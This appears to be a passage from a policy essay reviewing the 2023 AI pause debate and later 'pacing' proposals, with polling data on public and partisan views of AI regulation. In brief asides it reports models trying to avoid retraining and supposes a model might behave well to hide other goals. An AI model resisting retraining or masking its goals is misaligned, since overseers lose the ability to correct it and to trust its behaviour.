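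During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The institute also wanted developers to help governments set up a dedicated AI regulator, track large computing clusters, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. Muehlhauser and the institute had disagreed for years about when to campaign, but the list he published a few weeks later, in spring 2023, included several of the same laws.

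Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the number eventually passed 31,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. The institute said systems following the new rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody knew how to show this for a large language model, let alone by September.

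Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his *Time* article of 29 March, he wrote that under anything like current conditions, the most likely result of building a superhuman AI was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for armed forces. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

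Readers accused him of calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional ones, which the allied countries should carry out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. His precedent was Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan, and wrote that he had spent 20 years looking for alternatives to it.

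No laboratory paused. A reader in the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* noted that Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing. At the end of October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety and security. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous* described the order as the most notable policy movement since the letter. The order did not include a pause, and its timing alone doesn't show that the letter contributed to it.

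### Protests and the case for them

That spring, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which held public protests to demand a pause. Its members wanted an international treaty to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They protested outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May and outside the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November. The protests were small, and no government took up the demand that year.

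Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American organisation, published the fullest argument for such campaigns in September. She had come from animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with food companies while others protest outside them or break into farms at night to film the animals. A company that fears the protesters has more reason to make concessions to the negotiators. Elmore thought almost everybody in AI safety was a negotiator. People took jobs at AI companies or quietly built relationships with officials, and the companies had little reason to give them what they wanted.

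She also argued that campaigners didn't need to work out a detailed policy first, because legislators and their staff would rewrite any proposal anyway. The public's role was to show what a law should achieve. "Pause AI" was short, and she thought it was hard to misinterpret in a harmful way. A pause would also require companies to prove that their systems were safe, rather than requiring everyone else to prove that they were dangerous.

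Polls suggested that the public would listen. In the week after the March letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the question and got 51%. But respondents may not care enough about AI to vote on it, and majority support for a pause does not show which kind of pause they would accept.

Elmore's argument is almost the reverse of Flynn's. She thought campaigners did not need to know which law was best, because nearly anything that slowed AI would help. But she recognised that some pauses might backfire, and that if a politician as divisive as Donald Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might quickly turn against it. She expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not safety campaigners took part.

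### Promises by companies

Others preferred to work with the companies. Under a responsible scaling policy, an AI company commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities as they grow more capable. The company states which safeguards each level of ability requires, and promises to pause if it can't put them in place. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a GovAI paper from the same month, proposed a collective version in which one company's worrying test results would lead the others to pause as well.

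In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, explained what he liked about Anthropic's version. The policy named concrete test results that would put a model in a more dangerous category, ASL-3. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals and other non-state groups would be unlikely to steal the model. It also had to define the next category, with its board's approval, before training anything beyond ASL-3. Christiano thought a very good policy might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He admitted that people could reasonably object to the word "responsible" if such a policy still left a 1% chance of extinction.

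In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023), Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, criticized Anthropic for not setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In other dangerous industries, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable and then has to show that the actual risk is lower. American regulators, for example, require a reactor design under which serious damage to the core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos also objected to a clause that could release Anthropic from its commitments. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a notice that governments should not adopt them as law.

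Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and had publicly called for a halt, made a more personal accusation with his co-author, Gabe. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop, but publicly endorsed scaling policies because these sounded more reasonable. They called this lying. They said it also hurt those who spoke frankly, because politicians heard that most of the field was content for companies to continue, and Anthropic's chief executive could present a moratorium as an extreme position.

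A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. That is true if they admit to wanting $20 when asked. Another commenter wondered whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the companies wanted to stop, since those who didn't had nothing to admit.

Leahy and Gabe singled out Christiano for his silence, but his essay appeared the same day. In it, he wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further but would be costly and politically difficult.

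On 27 October, Karnofsky went further in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop making AI more capable in general and stop building the chips most useful for large training runs, possibly for decades. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, and did not think the world could prepare in that time. But he feared that campaigning would produce only a partial pause, which might make matters worse. He tentatively thought that an American law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good, but that a poorly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad.

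Karnofsky supported a pause in principle but had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular policy. He thought somebody should try to mobilise the public, if only to find out whether it was possible. He was putting his own effort into scaling policies, which could also appeal to people who thought the danger small or distant. Companies could try out rules, discover their faults and improve them, while good regulation might take a long time to write. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader, who found his views on the danger very close to their own, wondered how far these interests explained why he favoured company policies over an immediate pause.

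Christiano, Karnofsky and Campos all thought that voluntary promises were not enough and that governments would have to regulate. They disagreed about how the promises would affect the chances of a good law. Christiano expected officials to learn from the companies' tests and procedures, and said he would have serious reservations about the promises if he thought they made regulation harder. Campos thought the promises would mislead officials into believing that the companies had the danger under control. Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might simply copy the companies' rules into law. But he expected this mainly where there was little political support for anything stricter, and he thought that in those cases even a conditional promise to pause would be an improvement.

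## Would the proposed policies have made AI safer?

Many people who doubted the proposals of 2023 were as worried about AI as the people who made them. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked some of them to debate an AI pause on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the forum's index, lists about 30 posts. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summed up the main ones in *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023). The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. None of them would defend a plain six-month pause, although many had signed the open letter asking for one.

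David Manheim, for example, wanted governments to stop training of more powerful models until they had set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would quickly approve small systems and minor new uses of existing systems, and would check new frontier models for signs of danger.

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, argued against any pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She thought the burden of proof lay with the campaigners, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe.

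### A jump when the pause ends

During a ban on training bigger models, chip makers keep making cheaper chips and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. When the ban ends, developers can use these improvements all at once. Their next models may be far more capable than any that safety researchers have studied, which would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. People in the field call this unused potential an "overhang".

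An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the jump depends on the rule. Let a developer's usable computing power be the power of the chips it can afford multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, and suppose that this grows threefold a year. After a two-year pause, developers can train with

3 × 3 = 9

times as much as before. They would have reached 9 without a pause too, but on the way they would have built models at about 3 and learned from them. The objection is therefore about suddenness, because the pause does not make AI more advanced at the end of the two years than it would otherwise have been.

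The government could let the limit double each year instead of freezing it. After two years developers would be using 4 times the original amount, and lifting the limit would allow a jump of 9 / 4 = 2.25 times. Or the government could freeze the limit and also stop the growth in chips. If chips account for 1.5-fold growth each year and methods for twofold growth, only the methods would improve during a two-year pause, and the jump would be 2 × 2 = 4 times.

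| Rule for two years | In use at the end | Available at the end | Jump when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9 | 9 | None |
| Training frozen | 1 | 9 | 9-fold |
| Training limit doubles each year | 4 | 9 | 2.25-fold |
| Training and chips frozen | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Training and chips frozen, methods improve at half speed | 1 | 2 | 2-fold |

A government can also spread out the jump after the two years end. If it triples the limit then and again every six months, developers catch up with the available computing power after a year, in three threefold steps instead of one ninefold step. Each step is as large as a normal year's growth, though the steps come twice as often.

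Belrose doubted that governments would manage anything so careful. She expected political pressure to lift a pause quickly once other countries began to catch up, and she thought chips were hard to restrict because so many people use them for other things. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic described the pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were ready. Belrose answered that calling it a stop-gap did not guarantee that those rules would come.

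She emphasized chips most. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, so it would grow at least 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Over two years it would grow only 1.7-fold, and better methods matter more. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, an eightfold gain in two years. At these two rates, a two-year pause would leave a jump of about 14-fold, and freezing chips would only reduce it to 8-fold. But Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and was writing for himself, expects methods to improve more slowly in a pause, partly because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

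It is less clear how dangerous such a jump would be. Belrose also argued that AI progress is gradual by default, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. If so, the jump after a pause would be milder. But GPT-3 had already shown that a modest fall in loss can bring large new abilities.

Progress also accelerated without a pause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that, from April 2024, the best score on an index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with new kinds of training. Safety researchers may therefore face sudden progress whether or not a government imposes a pause, which makes the overhang a weaker reason not to pause.

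By late 2026 many people who wanted to slow AI were discussing "pacing", which means adjusting the speed of development instead of stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder, but sees pacing as different. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal is similar to the policy in the table's third row, except that the limit rises as safety research advances, not as time passes.

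*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Models would keep improving under the cap, so safety researchers would still see the intermediate steps. But the company would keep its chips, so it could return to its earlier share on the day the cap ended. In the paper's example, that share is 64%, more than four times the cap. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers a rule that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until it is some months old. Leaving politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine this rule with the cap.

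### The careful stop and others continue

A pause restricts only the developers who obey it. Belrose expected the least careful researchers to work for companies in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. Belrose also expected illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad, and other governments to invest heavily while they had the chance to get ahead.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had told a similar story a few months earlier in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (1a3orn, 2023). A frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies, and some of their researchers move to India and Australia. One to four years later, AI has reached the same point as before, but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did on small systems in the meantime proves useless. 1a3orn did not think these exact events were likely, but expected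 something like them if the most worried people got their way. Strict licensing could have the same effect as a pause, so the objection applies to any rule burdensome enough that developers would move abroad to avoid it.

Manheim answered that countries had kept some agreements of this kind, such as the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the arms treaties that had limited the number of nuclear powers. By the end of the debate, he conceded that a full moratorium on AI would be harder to get than he had argued.

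Whether a rival would join depends partly on what it believes. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes to build it. If we count extinction as 0, survival in a world led by the first country as 1, and survival in a world that neither leads as *s*, then when the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to the first country and holding back is worth 0.9*s*. In that case it should hold back if *s* is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, the first country does better by rushing too.

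As in Grace's game, each side wants to copy the other, and an agreement could hold without much enforcement. But a government that thinks the danger isn't real values rushing at 1 and holding back at *s*, so it rushes whatever its rival does. Carlsmith accepts that this could make the real situation worse than the example.

There was little sign of agreement in 2026. When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a purely American slowdown would still slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. This argument is stronger if more of China's progress comes from copying.

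Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" that November, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed and wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, a long pause by one country would fail, but a short one is worth accepting to find out whether the other will join.

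Even a treaty that both countries signed might not hold for long. If methods improve at the rate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks officials can monitor large data centres much more easily than research. In December 2026 Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and often considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for treaties that rely on counting chips, since dangerous training runs might soon be small enough to hide. A reader pointed out that the most powerful models may have used more. Either way, a limit on computing power has to be lowered as methods improve, which Yudkowsky's 2023 plan already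 required.

### Safety researchers need something to study

Belrose thought a pause would also damage the research it was supposed to allow. Engineers make complicated systems safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory. In her view, they achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. A pause would confine them to models like GPT-4, which she thought already behaved about as well as one could ask, and they would go back to speculating.

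Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers about this, and they said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Other participants doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour revealed much about its goals, because an AI with different goals might also say nice things to the people who control it. In *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* (Bensinger, 2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a long pause because humanity had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable and would have very little time to learn once it existed.

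Later evidence supports part of Belrose's argument and weakens another. By 2025 researchers had seen models try to avoid retraining, which suggests that stronger models did give them important things to study, but also that alignment was not going as well as she believed.

Her argument is stronger against an early pause than a late one. Alexander described a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to work on, and restart before less careful rivals caught up. He recognized that this requires knowing when AI is about to become dangerous and how far behind the rivals are. Carlsmith wants any restraint to leave room for alignment research, particularly research done by AI systems, because human researchers are few and slow. A law that limits only the size of new models would allow most of this research.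 It would not allow experiments on the next generation of models, and those experiments matter most if lessons from weaker models don't carry over.

Manheim came to think that people in the debate differed mainly in their predictions, not their values. Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, and he believed most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

### A pause that nobody can end

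Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI worried that a pause might last too long. In Alexander's summary, he pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. In 2011 the German government suspended part of its nuclear power programme for what it said would be three months, and the suspension became a complete phase-out.

Barnett thought AI could go the same way. In his scenario, a pause ends by law when developers prove their models safe. Nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions, so the government extends the pause. Each extension makes the eventual jump in AI capabilities larger, which gives officials another reason not to lift it. Meanwhile training gets cheaper, and the authorities have to monitor smaller and smaller computers in every country. Eventually the pause either collapses or requires something like a global police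 state. Belrose agreed, and considered permanent worldwide tyranny a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. He expected even voters who dislike AI to object once the rules applied to their own laptops. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into a forecasting tool, its date for transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. But he was not completely reassured, because California had nearly stopped housing construction without a police state. Barnett replied that a ban on AI must hold everywhere to work, whereas a local ban on housing still works if people build elsewhere.

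Manheim accepted that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely after everyone agreed it was irrelevant. The record of American referendums gives some reason to think it could, though companies with a lot of money at stake would keep people from forgetting about a pause.

The fear of an endless pause is in tension with the fear of a jump, because a jump requires the pause to end. A single pause can't do both kinds of harm in full, but someone who can't predict which will happen has to consider both.

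How long a pause should last depends on what else might go wrong during it. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance each year of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, and a 0.75% chance each year that any given person dies. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much one cares about future generations. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

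Alexander was gloomier about a future without AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of ruin or steep decline within a century. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure for other catastrophes, though it also covers outcomes short of extinction. Alexander was still willing to consider a short, carefully designed pause. Barnett's objection is strongest against a law that demands proof of safety and has no end date, and much weaker against one that expires after two years unless legislators renew it.

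### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

1a3orn's essay was about regulation in general. In one of its stories, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. The regulator, however, is holding up the release because the model has trouble recognising people with partly shaved heads or facial tattoos, and Alice's manager orders her to work only on that. Congress passed the rules before anyone had invented the method behind the new model, and everybody knows they are out of date.

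The harm comes from a company's limited number of safety staff spending their time on what the law requires and no longer looking for dangers it doesn't cover. 1a3orn expected this to happen almost everywhere, because AI safety researchers disagree so much about what safety requires that any rule will look misdirected to most of them.

Companies may also redesign their products to fit the rules. Belrose predicted that they would build models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* (2023) predicts that companies would describe a new and more dangerous model as a slight revision of an old one to avoid recertifying it, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8.

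The 2026 proposals have the same weakness. Pachocki wanted to base his common limits partly on a model's loss in predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that this measure leaves out a later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its models much more capable in that stage. Kaplan wrote that any complete system would need to make up for the measure's drawbacks.

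Alexander replied that regulators usually err by blocking too much, so AI rules would probably slow everything down, including whatever is dangerous. He admitted that this reply was depressing. He also claimed that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it created its nuclear regulator in 1975, which overlooks the nearly harmless accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The reply works if regulators slow the whole industry, but not in Alice's case, where the model is released as soon as she has fixed the trivial fault. Aviation rules have made flying safer despite similar problems, but 1a3orn thought that people agree far more about what makes an aeroplane safe than about what makes an AI model safe. The objection therefore applies most to detailed tests written into law, and less to a duty to report accidents, since the reports may reveal dangers that nobody had thought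 to test for.

### Who gains power?

Licensing obviously benefits the companies that can afford it. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a law forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence, which makes the useful open-source models illegal. Everyone has to buy AI from a few big companies, whose profits double. These companies soon produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States and more or less dictate government policy. In a further story, officials approve huge training runs for military contractors, whom the officials know and regard as national assets, but refuse computing power for a harmless safety experiment.

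Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how capture might increase the risk from AI. Another reader summed up the supporters' position by saying that they admit regulation often misfires but believe a world without it is "even more doomed". That belief is a reason to attempt some regulation, but it doesn't answer Ngo's question of whether a captured regulator might be worse than none.

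People outside the safety community shared this fear. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if AI does become powerful enough to threaten everyone, rules that restrict the models themselves could give a few organisations a monopoly on it, creating a disastrous imbalance of power between them and everyone else.

But *All Watched Over* (2026) suggests that concentrated power could be the "default path", because better AI takes more money, data and electricity, and few organisations have enough of them. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, also expected AI to concentrate power, and judged each rule by whether it would speed this up. A pause covering every leading company would let smaller ones catch up, but a pause covering only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. Licensing could also either speed up or slow down the concentration of power,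 depending on how large a model has to be before it needs a licence.

Carlsmith distinguishes national regulators from international ones. An aviation authority can ground an aeroplane without building any, and several manufacturers can go on competing under its rules. He thinks AI companies could similarly submit evidence of safety to a national agency. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this job. If Chinese officials helped to check an American model, the United States would assume that they were passing its secrets to their government. The countries might then pool their work in a single project, or one of them might enforce the rules through military strength. Either arrangement would concentrate power far more than a licensing office does.

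### What does this mean for the proposals of 2023?

Several opponents of a pause were open to milder laws. Barnett was sympathetic to licences for releasing powerful systems and to compulsory liability insurance, though he said much would depend on the details. Muehlhauser's list of twelve policy ideas did not include a pause. The table shows how the objections apply to a pause and to two of the policies on his list.

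| Objection | Pause on frontier training | Licence for frontier models | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress jumps when the limit ends | Yes | Only if officials refuse most licences | No |
| Careful developers stop while others continue | Yes | Yes, if the conditions are costly | Hardly |
| Alignment researchers lack strong models | Yes | Only if officials refuse most licences | No |
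| The limit becomes indefinite | Yes | Yes, if nobody can meet the standard | The duty may last, but does little harm |
| The rule targets the wrong thing | Yes, if it measures models badly | Yes | Yes, but reports can reveal new dangers |
| Large companies or states gain power | Mainly states | Both | Hardly |

If officials grant licences readily, licensing avoids most of the problems of a pause, but it can still favour large companies and lead safety staff to work on the wrong dangers. If officials almost never grant one, licensing amounts to a pause. Reporting duties avoid nearly all the objections because they leave developers free to continue their work. For the same reason, they would do little to address the concerns of someone like Bensinger, who thinks nobody yet knows how to build smarter-than-human AI safely and that developers therefore have to stop.

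## Would campaigning cost the safety community its credibility and allies?

People who campaign for a good law can damage their reputation or make needless enemies. The economist Tyler Cowen, an outsider, raised a version of this objection in his reply to Muehlhauser's twelve ideas. He could accept some of them if officials applied them liberally. But he thought merely proposing security features on chips would "hurt the EA brand", and he complained that nobody had even modelled the fears behind the list.

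Effective altruism's reputation was already in trouble because its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lost his cryptocurrency exchange in a fraud scandal five months earlier. Any further harm from a list of policies would be hard to detect. A longtermist might also accept some harm to the movement's reputation in exchange for a law that made extinction less likely, though the harm would matter more if it made officials stop listening.

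### If the catastrophe does not come soon

Brundage warned in 2017 that sensational analysis could discredit the field. If campaigners tell a senator that AI could kill everyone, and five years later it hasn't, the senator may ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is better.

How much trust the campaigners deserve to lose depends on what they predicted. Say the senator starts out thinking it equally likely that they are right and that there is no danger at all. If they put the risk at 3% a year, five quiet years had a probability of 0.97^5, or 0.86, even if they were right. The senator's confidence in them should therefore fall only from 50% to

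0.86 / (0.86 + 1) = 46%.

If they had predicted a 50% chance of disaster within the five years, it should fall to 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. Real senators may forget the percentage and remember only that somebody predicted the end of the world.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 included no date or probability, so a year without a catastrophe could not refute it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write a White House blueprint for AI rights, was unhappy with such warnings. He wanted to know what they were based on, how likely the events they described were and how certain anybody was.

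So far the public has not stopped worrying. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that in various polls since 2023 about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The questions differed, so the figures don't show that concern rose. They also measure fear of AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. The Quinnipiac poll followed a wave of news about rogue AI agents. A long period without incidents would test the objection much better, but there hasn't been one.

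### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics thought the warnings did immediate damage by drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and asked people to discuss actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This argument justifies discussing extinction but doesn't show that the discussion has no side effects.

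Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several dangers.

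The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction gave present harms a rating 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale of how much they would matter if they occurred, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This effect did not appear in the third, larger experiment. People in all groups considered present harms more likely than extinction.

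This is good evidence about members of the public who have just read some headlines, but not about legislators, who have time for only a few bills. Venkatasubramanian said that people in the field felt they would "get one shot" before Congress lost interest in AI. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank that had warned Congress about catastrophic AI risks, answered that analysts could study both kinds of danger at once. They can, but that doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress's limited attention.

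Campaigners may have the opposite problem, that present harms draw attention away from extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for laws that would also reduce existential risk. This might work, but a law written to protect jobs would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. Campaigners who talk about jobs because extinction polls badly could also be accused of dishonesty, as Leahy and Gabe accused supporters of scaling policies.

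### Would AI safety become a party issue?

In 2022 the head of the Long-Term Future Fund said that one reason to be strict about funding policy projects was the danger of making an issue partisan. Berger and Oehlsen also consider it a mistake to pull safety into "straightforward partisan frames", because making policy in America usually requires support from both parties. Elmore expected AI to become partisan whatever safety campaigners did.

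For several years, campaigning didn't cost the safety community its credibility or allies. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, written before the 2024 election, cites a poll in which slightly more Republicans than Democrats wanted policy to keep AI from quickly becoming superhuman. The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for regulation, but Pew's surveys show a similar pattern. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, and by June 2025 the two parties were equally worried, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

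During 2026 Democrats became clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a 22-point gap between the parties in a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The gap was 24 points in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Gallup had found a smaller gap in 2025 when it asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the most useful comparison, because Navigator had also asked about regulation ten months earlier.

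| When | Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 election | AI Policy Institute, in Tech Newsday | Policy should stop AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities | 75% | 80% |
| 2025 | Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
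| December 2025 | Navigator Research | More regulation of AI | 63% | 59% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

In Navigator's polls, the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13. Chance may explain part of that, since each party makes up only a fraction of the sample. But the gap grew because Democrats moved towards regulation while Republicans stayed about where they were, so the polls don't show the Republican backlash that the fund's head and others had reason to fear.

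Safety campaigns also probably didn't cause the split. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His voters seem to agree. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). They were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. In a Fox News poll in May, the parties differed by only 6 points on whether to put the public interest first, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted America to act alone. The disagreement over coordination is more worrying for anyone who thinks AI safety needs a treaty.

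Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. Three polls in September 2026 asked voters which party they trusted on AI or which had the advantage. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a slight Republican lead in one. Democrats were well ahead in another, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost level, and 39% of adults trusted neither.

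The answers depend a good deal on which downsides of regulation a question mentions. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% opposed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters whose questions included counterarguments. Respondents chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Between a temporary ban and no rules, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. So most voters would accept a temporary ban but would rather have mandatory standards.

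Legislators can still ignore what a majority wants if those people vote on other issues. When Trippenbach's foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Navigator found that by October 2026 more Americans wanted AI to be a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

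### The companies' goodwill

A company under attack may stop sharing information with safety researchers or listening to them. Karnofsky had a lot to lose from such a conflict in 2023 because he was working on scaling policies, which companies adopt voluntarily. Grace had also met people who felt campaigning against their friends' employers would be a betrayal.

Elmore answered that companies concede more to polite negotiators when there are protesters outside. Other advocates replied that the community was already too close to the companies to judge them fairly. The community did have many ties to them, besides Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board and Karnofsky's marriage to its president. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's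 software company in 2016. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, which removes one motive for favouring the company, though friendship remains another.

These ties didn't always lead to agreement about policy. Altman urged Congress to license the developers of advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

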